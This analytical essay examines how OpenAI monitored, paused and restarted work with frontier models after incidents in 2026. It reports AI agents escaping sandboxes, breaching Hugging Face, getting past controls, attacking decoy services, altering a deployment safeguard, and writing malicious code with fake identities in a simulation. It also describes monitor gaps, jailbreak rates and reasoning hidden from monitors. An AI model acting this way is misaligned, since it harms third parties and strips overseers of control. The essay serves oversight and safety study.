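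In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps and post its results only to Slack. Under the public benchmark's instructions, participants submit results on GitHub. The model followed those instructions, spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, and published its work on GitHub. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in theirs. In another task, the model took steps that could each look acceptable on their own but together got it past a control that had blocked it.

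OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks, and built a monitor that evaluates the whole session rather than one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It gave no numbers, and the model may not have misbehaved in the same way during the replay. In one of the "low-severity" misses, the model tried to shut down every program it had permission to stop on its machine, which did no damage because the command timed out. Developers should grade a near miss like this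 by what the model tried to do.

OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before 20 July and had seen no serious circumvention since. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed its own work somewhat. The blogger Zvi, who quotes him in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, considered the withdrawal good news but warned that a developer who only patches one problem after another will eventually face a disaster.

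The July attack partly supports his view. By then OpenAI had made monitoring a condition of employees' access to this model, but not of its hacking tests.

### How coverage widened

Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier RL runs. It considered these the riskiest because they can combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. The ExploitGym tests involved much the same combination but were not monitored.

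| Date in 2026 | Work that OpenAI monitored or required staff to monitor |
|---|---|
| Before July | Selected high-risk work, mainly internal deployments and frontier RL runs |
| After the July incident | All RL training and evaluations with tools, for models of GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above |
| From 7 August | Also all Astra inference with tools |
| By 29 October | All RL runs, evaluations and tool-using environments for models at least as capable as Astra; most work with models above GPT-5.5 Thinking; all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent |
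| By 18 November | All internal deployments of frontier models that use tools |

The second of these rules closed the gap that mattered in July, since it covered any hacking test with Sol. But it still depended on the kind of job somebody was running, so it was unclear whether it covered employees' everyday use of Sol. The Astra rule of 7 August avoided this problem by covering every use with tools. A rule like that takes more resources, but staff can apply it without first classifying the job, and nobody can get around it by classifying the job differently.

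In August, OpenAI required monitoring for all RL and evaluations with tools at Sol's level. By late October, according to Diario TI, monitoring covered "most" of the work done with models OpenAI considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, a group that should include Sol. The unmonitored work may have involved no tools, or OpenAI may not yet have met its own requirement.

If OpenAI published the share of agentic sessions that its monitors cover, outsiders could check how complete its monitoring is. CNA reported that METR and Redwood Research, in their pilot review, estimated that the monitors could have covered only about 75% to 94% of internal agents' activity on GPT-5.5 or models at least as powerful. They also found flaws in the system as of 21 July, and METR has not verified that these have been fixed.

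### From the first flag to a decision

OpenAI described its expanded system on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The system reviews activity in stages, giving most of it a light check and reserving intensive checks for suspicious activity. Small classifiers first look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the reviewer finds anything suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. For sensitive work, including evaluations and RL, another automated stage compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* adds that frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic go straight to the AI reviewer.

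OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the classifiers did not flag. This sample is useful for discovering kinds of misbehaviour that the classifiers miss, but it would rarely stop a single dangerous session, which has a one-in-twenty chance of selection. If the same unfamiliar misbehaviour occurs in 45 sessions, the chance that at least one enters the sample is about 90% (1 − 0.95^45 ≈ 0.90), though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

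Under the August rule, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flagged concerning activity. If the system identified a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it would page the safety, security and research teams, who then had 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm was false. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

The second deadline matters more because it determines what happens when people are unsure. In late June, on-call staff investigated an alert from an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop. Under the August rule, they would have had to stop the run for a highest-priority alert of that kind unless they could show that nothing was wrong. People investigating an ambiguous alert at night will often be unsure, so this default will apply in many cases.

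But the two deadlines do not guarantee a pause within an hour of the agent's action, because the first begins only when the system surfaces the activity, which may be some time later. For frontier RL and internal Codex use, OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. If the review, the alert and the human decision each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could act for an hour and a half before anybody paused it.

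That would have been fast enough in July, because the agents took more than 30 hours to get from their first escape to Hugging Face's systems. It would have been too slow for the long-horizon model, which needed an hour to get out of a sandbox and presumably only moments to publish. An agent can also delete data in seconds. The deadlines can help stop an attack that takes many steps, but a developer has to rely on isolation and limited permissions to prevent quick harm.

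By October, high-priority alerts typically reached OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. However, false alarms kept the company from paging staff around the clock for all its work. Diario TI reports that OpenAI paged responders at any hour only for frontier training. The company limited paging for other traffic to working hours and had turned it off for internal Codex traffic.

This is a serious weakness in the rule, because by that description a hacking test would not wake anyone at night. A 40-hour working week leaves 76% of the week uncovered, and the intrusion at Hugging Face began on a Saturday. Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody clears a critical alert within 30 minutes. With that safeguard, the agent would not keep running if the responder slept through an alert,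 though the company would lose some computing time.

### Who may stop the work

The August rule made three teams jointly responsible for pausing work, and OpenAI did not explain what happens if they disagree. The research team knows the job best and can often explain an odd result quickly, but it also loses the most from a pause. The long-horizon monitor had a similar weakness, since it let the user decide whether to continue. A user can sensibly judge whether an agent misunderstood a request, but a suspected escape from a sandbox threatens other people, so someone else should make that decision. The simplest solution would be to let any of the three teams stop the work on its own.

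Whoever makes the decision also needs a reliable way to carry it out. Research code changes often and differs between teams, so a stop button built into each job might fail when somebody needs it. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that cuts off the model's output instead (OpenAI, *Control Room*). Raj (2026) explains how it works in *Stopped in 35 secs*. Each research job gets an ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the ID is still authorised before producing output. If a monitor requests a job's termination through Control Room, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests.

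This design makes a monitoring requirement enforceable, because a central service can block a job from running. OpenAI requires every research job with agentic inference to have an approved safety case, which could include proof that the monitors are on. But Control Room stops only the model. A program that an agent has already started may keep running, so responders still have to examine the affected systems and contain the damage.

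Monitors can stop a job, but OpenAI does not let them change the reward for a flagged attempt. If a model received a lower reward whenever its reasoning revealed misconduct, it might learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it, an effect OpenAI has observed. For this reason, the company also keeps the flagged attempt in the training data. Training can continue during the investigation.

This policy keeps the monitors useful, but training may then reward an attempt that OpenAI knows is bad. The developer has to discourage the behaviour another way, such as by repairing the task or the grader. OpenAI said in August that it was improving the models that assign rewards so that they discourage unsafe behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, adds that the company tracks misalignment flags throughout an RL run and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify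 training. The flags can therefore reveal a worsening trend even if no single alert justifies a stop.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20%, but it varies substantially between workloads. The figure applies only to inference, not to a whole training run, which also uses computing power to adjust the weights.

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 GPUs for 30 days, and 70% of the work is inference:

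10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million GPU-hours in total

7.2 million × 0.7 = 5.04 million GPU-hours of inference

5.04 million × 0.2 ≈ 1 million GPU-hours of monitoring

Monitoring adds 14% to the run's compute. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that adds about $3 million to the run's $21.6 million cost. If the developer has no spare GPUs, the run takes a little over 34 days instead of 30. That delay matters, but it is short compared with OpenAI's two-week RL pause.

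Staff time can limit monitoring more than computing power does. Suppose agents complete a million sessions and the monitors raise a false alarm in 0.1% of them, or 1,000 sessions. If one person needs 30 minutes to clear each alarm, clearing them all takes 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. If one person from each of the three teams has to respond, it takes 1,500 hours of staff time.

Suppose an automated second review correctly dismisses 95% of the false alarms before anyone is paged. Staff then have 50 left to clear, which takes 25 hours of staff time if one person reviews each alarm, or 75 hours if three people do.

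| Across a million sessions | No second review | With second review |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms that reach staff | 1,000 | 50 |
| Time with one responder per alarm | 500 hours | 25 hours |
| Time with three responders per alarm | 1,500 hours | 75 hours |

False alarms also interrupt the work. Suppose all the sessions belong to the imagined run, staff fail to clear 5% of the alarms in time, and each failure stops the whole run for an hour. Without the second review, the developer would lose 50 hours on 10,000 GPUs, or 500,000 GPU-hours, half as much as the monitoring uses. With the second review, it would lose about 25,000 GPU-hours.

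The second review will sometimes dismiss a real alarm. Suppose 20 of the million sessions are dangerous and the first stage catches 18. If the second review passes on 90% of those, or about 16, the developer misses about two that the first stage had caught. But the second review also raises the share of alerts reaching people that concern a real problem from under 2% to about 24%. Without it, people would find so few real problems that they would soon stop looking carefully, and the developer would probably miss more than two of the 18.

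False alarms are a practical problem even for strong monitors. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, and reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The ratio would be worse where misbehaviour is rarer. False alarms help explain why OpenAI limited its paging hours, and why a developer that wants people on call at all times needs to use computing power to check alarms before paging anyone.

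### Replaying the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the agents' recorded activity from July with the new monitors running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its responders would have had time to intervene "well before our models were able to access external services", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

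The replay is good evidence that the new system can recognise this attack, but weaker evidence that it would recognise the next one, because OpenAI had already learned from this one. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent check. The replay could not test whether staff would act on an alert. An earlier alert would have prevented the attack only if somebody had acted on it, and staff had resumed the hacking tests despite earlier warnings.

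On 20 September, a research model reached a public chatbot through a misconfigured service. This incident was a better test because nobody had planned it. Business Today reported that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still going. This response was well inside both August deadlines. However, it is only one case, and a developer cannot tell from successful alerts how many incidents its monitors missed.

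OpenAI also tests the monitors on simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. Monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on Terra or Luna, two other models in the GPT-5.6 series, although OpenAI had tuned the monitoring instructions for Sol. The company did not publish the detection rates in its October account, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the monitors provide, even though they can compare the monitors' cost with that of a pause.

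Those rates may also fall as models improve. OpenAI says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their chains of thought reveal. A developer could then monitor every session and meet every deadline, but learn less from each session. OpenAI now measures, during training and before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour in a model. A rule that makes monitoring a condition of agentic work should also set a minimum for that measure and require tighter isolation for any model that falls below it.

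## Deciding when paused work may resume

In September 2026, OpenAI was slow to stop work after an alarm, and it then had to decide when it was safe to start again.

### A run that kept going after the alarm

On 20 September, a research model in training reached a public chatbot through a misconfigured DNS service. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a reviewer acknowledged the alert minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. NDTV reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, and quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

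Apparently some staff thought the run could continue because it hadn't stopped automatically. But under OpenAI's August rule for highest-priority alerts, staff were expected to pause a run unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An alert about a model reaching the internet surely belonged in that class, so the pause came about two hours late. The delay seems to have done little harm, because the model had only limited access and was trying to identify the author of a blog post. An agent working on a hacking task could have done much more harm in that time.

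The August rule relied on three teams, and people in a group can easily wait for someone else to act. A pause rule should therefore name a person on each shift who can stop any job without asking the team that owns it. That person also needs a way to stop the job that works even if the job's own software ignores the instruction. OpenAI's later Control Room system provides this by blocking any further model output for a stopped job.

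The rule must also define what counts as dealing with an alert. OpenAI published guidelines for training on 28 September, eight days after the incident. According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, they call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. That would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert almost at once. An automatic pause of this kind helps when the responder is asleep, but not when they acknowledge the alert and are unsure how to respond. The safeguard OpenAI described in late October is better because it would pause the work unless somebody clears the alert.

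By November OpenAI had a stricter rule for models that reach the internet during training. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes an automatic stop whenever monitoring detects that a model has done so, without anyone first having to judge the model's intentions. This suits OpenAI's offline training environments, where a model has no legitimate reason to be on the internet.

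### Eleven days in September

After the incident, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models. It resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research environments. The Tribune reports that OpenAI based the restart on this security testing, the repairs that followed, and improvements to its monitoring and shutdown systems.

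These conditions match what went wrong, since the repairs dealt with the escape route and the other work dealt with the failed shutdown. But OpenAI explained them publicly on 23 October, three weeks after deciding it had met them, and gave no measure of how reliable the shutdown system had to be. Outsiders could not have known beforehand what would justify a restart, or whether OpenAI relaxed its conditions as the pause grew more expensive.

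OpenAI itself judged whether the conditions for resuming work were met. Under its framework, the Safety Advisory Group advises and the leadership decides. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also promised to reassess safeguards when new evidence emerges, and an escape is new evidence. In a looser account of the process in November, OpenAI wrote that its decisions about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves open whether the group has to approve a restart.

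The outside checks came after this decision or covered something else. The Straits Times reported that one of the flaws METR and Redwood Research found in the monitoring system over the summer could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. By 22 October, METR and Redwood had still not verified the repairs. METR will also assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, but under an agreement OpenAI announced in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In mid-October, US government agencies published guidance on handling incidents during training and evaluation, which also came too late.

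The restart may well have been justified, since OpenAI had found and repaired real weaknesses and would not necessarily have found more in a longer pause. But the people who decided to restart were also losing training time every day they waited. Anthropic's conditions for restarting external cyber evaluations that summer were more concrete, because someone outside its management could check whether they had been met, for example whether a tester had confirmed that the sandbox had no internet access.

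A developer could protect itself from this pressure by writing the restart conditions on the day the pause begins. "Improve the shutdown system" is a poor condition because almost any change would satisfy it. "The shutdown system works in 300 unannounced drills in a row" is better because a single failed drill would show that the condition hasn't been met. The developer would still have to explain why passing such tests makes the work safe enough, and it could do so in a safety case.

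### What a safety case has to show

A safety case sets out the reasons for believing that a particular use of a system is safe enough, together with the evidence for each reason. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into an objective, arguments that the developer has met the objective, evidence for those arguments, and the conditions under which the case holds (its scope). The objective is the main claim, such as that the chance of a certain kind of accident is below a stated figure. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer persuades them otherwise.

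Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, safety had mostly meant following fixed design rules, and critics objected that a company could follow every rule without examining whether the whole system was safe. A safety case for AI has to go further than a security checklist and explain, for example, why an agent could not use a DNS service to escape, or why the developer would catch it in time if it did.

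A good case also lists the findings that would defeat its claim. Some would contradict the claim directly, such as a new flaw that lets an agent out of its sandbox. Others would only remove the support for it. Suppose a model behaved well in 500 tests and its developer then learns that it had recognised them as tests. The model may still be safe, but the results no longer give much reason to think so.

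The simplest safety case is that a model is too weak to cause serious harm even if it tries. Buhl and colleagues use this argument in their illustration, where the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. OpenAI can hardly argue this way about cyberattacks by Astra, because it said on 1 September that it believed the model met the Critical threshold. It has to argue that its safeguards will hold or that the model will not use its ability to do harm. OpenAI says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training, so for now its cases have to rest mainly on isolation and monitoring. Buhl and colleagues warned in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems.

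### Requiring a case before training continues

OpenAI published its guidelines on 28 September, while its own training was paused. It wants developers to produce documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, it wrote, this would be a full safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

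The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the developer would fix practice tasks that reward cheating and check whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. For containment, the developer would keep testing its own sandboxes by attacking them and store records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. Monitoring would have to catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds.

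Under OpenAI's guidelines, a colleague of the team that wrote the case also writes a dissent report, looking for holes in the argument and independently estimating the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The developer must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone later discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw.

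IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese technology news report, adds that performance reviews would hold the leaders in charge of a run accountable for its safety case and any incidents. Developers would also need to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as writing training data or grading another model's work. This matters for a restart because repairing a sandbox does not remove what a misbehaving model has already passed on to other models.

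The veto is the strongest part of the proposal, since the head of safety could stop a run even if everybody in research wanted it to continue. It is unclear how this fits with the 2025 framework, which gives the final decision to OpenAI's leadership. All the reviewers work for the company. Auditors would get enough access to check a case but would have no veto. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the proposal would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried all of it out.

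OpenAI was still putting these practices in place when it restarted training three days later, so the runs that resumed on 1 October probably did not all have complete safety cases. By November it had made part of the proposal binding, and research jobs in which a model uses tools now need an approved safety case. If OpenAI applies this rule strictly, a team can no longer restart such a job just because the last known flaw is fixed.

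### A short case for one training run

Suppose a developer wants to restart a 14-day RL run in which a model as capable as Astra practises writing software in offline sandboxes. The developer aims for a less than one in 1,000 chance that an agent reaches the internet during the run and stays connected for more than 30 minutes. This target applies only to this run, in this environment, with this version of the monitors. All the figures below are invented.

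| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents will not reach the internet | Teams of agents made 60 attempts to get out of a copy of the environment, each lasting 14 days, and all failed | A flaw shared by several barriers, or a difference between the copy and the real environment |
| If an agent does, monitors will alert staff within 10 minutes | Staff staged 300 escapes, and the monitors flagged all of them in time | A way for agents to hide their actions |
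| Somebody or something will stop the run within another 20 minutes | All 300 unannounced drills succeeded | A failed stop, or a shift without anyone authorised to act |
| The run will not teach the model to look for ways out | Reviewers confirmed that the model can solve every task with the tools provided | A rise in flagged attempts as training continues |

By the 3/n rule of thumb, the 60 failed attacks leave a chance of escape of up to about 5%. The 300 staged escapes and the 300 drills each leave a chance of failure of up to about 1%. The run goes badly wrong if an agent escapes and either the alert or the stop fails:

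0.05 × (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.001

This equals the limit of one in 1,000. The claim about what the model learns has no figure, but the other claims depend on it. If training makes the model better at escaping, the attacks will have tested the sandbox against a weaker opponent than the model inside it.

The dissent report's author points out that the same model carried out all 60 attacks with much the same methods. Those attacks may be worth only 15 independent ones, in which case the chance of escape could be as high as about 18%. The overall chance would then be about 0.0036, or one in 280, and the case fails. The training team could commission more varied attacks or propose a shorter run. The author might also object to multiplying the figures, since an agent clever enough to break out may be better than average at hiding from the monitors.

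Now suppose that an agent escapes and the automatic stop fails, as happened in September. The containment claim is false, and the 300 successful drills failed to reveal a weakness in the stop. If the stop works only half the time, even the original 5% chance of escape leaves about a 2.5% chance, or one in 40, that an agent escapes and isn't stopped. Every other run that relies on the same stop has the same weakness, whether or not its agents have misbehaved. This is a good reason to pause a whole class of work after one incident, as OpenAI did. To restart, the developer has to repair the stop and repeat the drills under conditions closer to those in which it failed.

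The evidence should also come from a source that the agent cannot change. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company argues that defenders should treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim and keep separate logs on the systems it reaches. In the imagined run, network logs would be better evidence than the agents' own transcripts that no agent got out.

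The case must also expire, because RL changes the model while the run continues. In an illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the case covers a year of expected improvements in the tools and prompts around a model, plus a limited amount of extra training, after which the developer has to write a new one. OpenAI has proposed basing common capability thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, InfoCom reports. RL often produces such gains, so perplexity would be a poor way to decide when this case expires. It would be better to run a hacking test every few days, and the case could expire as soon as the model in training outscores the model that carried out the attacks.

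### What safety engineers find missing

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for AI have taken the name from older industries without most of the practice. Researchers often justify safety cases by their record in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if AI developers leave out what those industries do.

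Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. Aerospace engineers begin the safety argument when they begin the design, and they keep revising the argument until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. In much of the AI literature, the argument that a model is safe to release rests instead on testers finding no dangerous behaviour in the finished model. Some researchers also propose separate cases for separate stages, such as pre-training. Feakins and colleagues think this hides how a decision at one stage can create a danger at another.

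They also criticize how AI researchers build the arguments. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why those results are sufficient. Safety engineers normally start by listing what could go wrong, then assess each danger and decide how much risk is acceptable. Without that work, a case can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

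OpenAI's proposal addresses some of this. It applies during training, requires a colleague to argue against the case, and requires a plan for pausing when new evidence undermines the case. But the case is due before an RL run starts or continues, when many of the important choices have already been made. OpenAI connected its July sandboxes to a shared package service long before anybody could have written a case for the ExploitGym tests. An engineer who listed the dangers while designing that network would have had to ask what an agent could do if it took over the service. The imagined case above has the same fault, because it includes tests of the barriers around the run but no assessment of whether a different design would need fewer of them.

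Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that have used them for decades, although most practitioners consider them effective. Others have warned that safety cases can create false confidence, because a good one is hard to write and review.

In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) doubts that better engineering practice would be enough. Long is a doctoral student in the safety assurance group at the University of York, where Feakins and colleagues also work. An engineer has to draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings, then show that the system is safe under specified conditions. Long argues that doing this for a highly capable AI soon raises unsolved scientific questions that researchers study in agent foundations, the basic theory of agents.

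The September incident shows why the boundary is difficult in practice. An agent that cannot finish its task may search for a way out of the conditions its designers assumed, which an aircraft does not do. A developer can't list every route such an agent might find, so its estimate of the chance of escape will always be the least reliable number in the case. It can measure much more directly how often its staff and software succeed in stopping a run, and it should not restart work until that rate is high.

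## Deciding whether to release the model

A developer that can safely train and test a model on its own computers may still be unable to sell it safely. Once the model is on sale, the developer can no longer keep it in an offline sandbox. Customers connect it to their own files, accounts and networks, usually with internet access, and a few of them will try to misuse it.

A model can also be fit to release to customers before its developer has a safe way to test it. OpenAI retrospectively tested its commercial safeguards and believes they would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began in tests run without those safeguards.

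### From research to customers

OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before it moves to external deployment. The protections that matter most are different at each stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Protections that carry most of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and evaluation teams | Isolation and monitoring |
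| Internal deployment | Employees doing real work | Alignment tests, a restricted first period of use, and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers, including any who mean harm | The model's own alignment and refusals, filters on dangerous requests, limits on accounts, and monitoring |

OpenAI does not yet fully rely on a model's alignment during research, because training is still changing the model. Strict isolation is impractical for employees' coding agents, so OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests and then restricted its use for an initial period before making it widely available to staff as a coding agent. Internal use can also reveal problems that tests miss, as it did with the long-horizon model that OpenAI withdrew.

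OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls alignment the "primary lever" against misaligned behaviour when customers use a model, and treats monitoring as an additional layer. A developer therefore needs better evidence of alignment to release a model than to continue developing it, because release removes much of the isolation that would contain a mistake.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical finding and, in the same post, declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. An internal safeguards report had informed the advisory group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. OpenAI published a summary of that report in the system card on 3 September, the day the release began. Outsiders other than the testers OpenAI had invited could not examine most of the evidence before customers began receiving the model.

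### Refusing people who want to attack

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get help that a model has been trained to refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI ran this test itself, without the filters it uses in its products.

Attacker models that had been told to get past GPT models wrote the prompts. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so Astra did not succeed merely by recognising familiar tricks. But OpenAI says Sol's low score is unsurprising because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. The gap between the two models is probably smaller on other requests. On a cyber safety scale from 0 to 1, Astra scored slightly lower than Sol on conversations from OpenAI's products (0.970 against 0.983) and slightly higher on the most realistic agentic tasks (0.997 against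 0.985).

A refusal rate of 91.5% would not stop a patient attacker by itself. Suppose somebody has ten jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working on Astra. The chance that at least one works is:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

With Sol's 41% failure rate, the same attacker would almost certainly succeed. Real jailbreaks often use the same method and so fail together, which would lower these figures. But a persistent attacker can also write more than ten jailbreaks.

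OpenAI therefore adds filters. For higher-risk uses, small classifiers read the model's internal activity as it writes an answer. If they detect a likely problem, the system stops sending text to the user while another check examines the content, then resumes or blocks the answer. OpenAI also makes the model refuse more requests from accounts that look risky.

Tests of the whole system gave encouraging but mixed results. Cyber jailbreaks from earlier reports no longer produced qualifying exploits on ExploitBench. OpenAI also hired four private companies to attack the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. But OpenAI's own searches, which had the advantage of access to Astra's reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that got help with exploits. OpenAI added protections and kept testing. It accepts that some widely usable jailbreaks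 probably exist for any such model, and aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

### The decoy test

OpenAI also built a test based on the July attack. The test used the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some of which may be impossible. As a decoy, OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the model had no permission to attack. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in about 56% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Astra did not try to attack them, and it solved 1.3% of the assigned tasks legitimately.

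OpenAI ran this test in a simulated environment where its cyber safeguards could observe the models but not block them, so the result reflects the models' own conduct rather than what customers would see. OpenAI had not built training tasks to resemble the test, though it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions elsewhere in training. An updated version of the test gave much the same result, with attempts in 59.6% of Sol's runs and none of Astra's.

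This is a large improvement on the behaviour that caused the July incident. However, OpenAI points out that the test used only two planted services and an unusual kind of task, so a score of zero does not prove that Astra will respect every boundary. In a set of office tasks where the models met an obstacle, such as an access error, that they should have left alone, Astra still looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations had low stakes, but customers' agents will meet such obstacles far more often than an unsolvable hacking test.

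OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff, with another model simulating the tools. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. In one flagged case, Astra changed a safeguard that allowed only the main version of the code to go live, so that it could deploy a version nobody had reviewed. The user had asked for an emergency deployment, but not for a change to the safeguard.

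### The UK institute's simulation

AISI tested Astra before its release and got a more worrying result, which OpenAI reported in the system card. AISI based the test on recent cases in which models attacked real open-source projects through their supply chains, the route by which code gets into software that other people use. Astra had to solve a difficult hacking challenge after previous attempts failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool, so Astra could not reach a real system.

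In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. It wrote malicious code for open-source projects and created fake identities to deceive their developers. It first made honest contributions to win their trust. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 runs (0.4%).

The system card does not state whether OpenAI's cyber classifiers were on. They were probably off, since OpenAI says AISI had disabled them in an earlier test of GPT-5.6 Sol to measure the model's underlying ability.

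This result and the decoy test's can both be true because the two tests gave Astra different ways to cheat. In the decoy test, Astra could cheat by breaking into a service beside its task, much as the July agents had, while in AISI's test it could cheat by deceiving strangers on what looked like the open internet. A model may learn not to tamper with a test's own infrastructure without also learning to leave other people's projects alone. The safeguards do not explain the difference, since they could not block anything in either test.

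The 91.5% refusal rate measures how often the model refuses users who ask for forbidden help, but AISI's simulated user had set a legitimate challenge and never requested an attack on outsiders.

Astra may also have behaved worse in AISI's test because it suspected that it was in a simulation. It often considered this possibility in its reasoning and sometimes noticed genuine errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly concludes that its targets are fake, the 12% is much less alarming. But AISI notes that in past incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before taking unauthorised actions. A model that attacks whenever it believes it is in a simulation could attack real targets if it makes the same mistake.

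In the runs AISI examined most closely, Astra always considered the scope of its task but often went beyond it anyway, so ignorance of the rules does not fully explain this behavior. It frequently tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

AISI's result should count for more in a release decision, because AISI is outside OpenAI and tested a situation less like the one OpenAI had just learned from. AISI deliberately created difficult conditions, so the 12% does not estimate how often customers will have this problem. Customers can take a simple precaution by stating explicitly what an agent may not touch, which lowered the rate to 0.4% in AISI's test. But that figure comes from two failures in 500 runs, so the true rate could be as high as about 1.4%, and a customer who runs thousands of such tasks also needs technical limits.

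### Watching customers' agents

OpenAI built a monitor for customers' use of Astra, modelled on the one it uses internally. The monitor reads the conversation and the agent's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a session if it finds signs of serious unauthorised activity. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may be able to review the action and let the agent continue. The task stops if the agent is running through the API, which other companies use to build on Astra.

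According to OpenAI's launch summary, this monitoring covers all of customers' tool use, but the system card lists exceptions. OpenAI does not apply it to one interface, in which the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some other requests, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot link the requests into one session or pause that session automatically. The monitor also runs alongside the agent rather than approving each step, so an agent can do harm before the monitor reacts. Inside OpenAI, isolation limits what an agent can reach in that time, but a customer's agent may not be isolated.

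Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol because it needs to write down less of its reasoning. AISI estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra can solve half of the mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. A LessWrong commentary on the system card calls a model that misbehaves less often but hides its actions better "exactly the scary combination".

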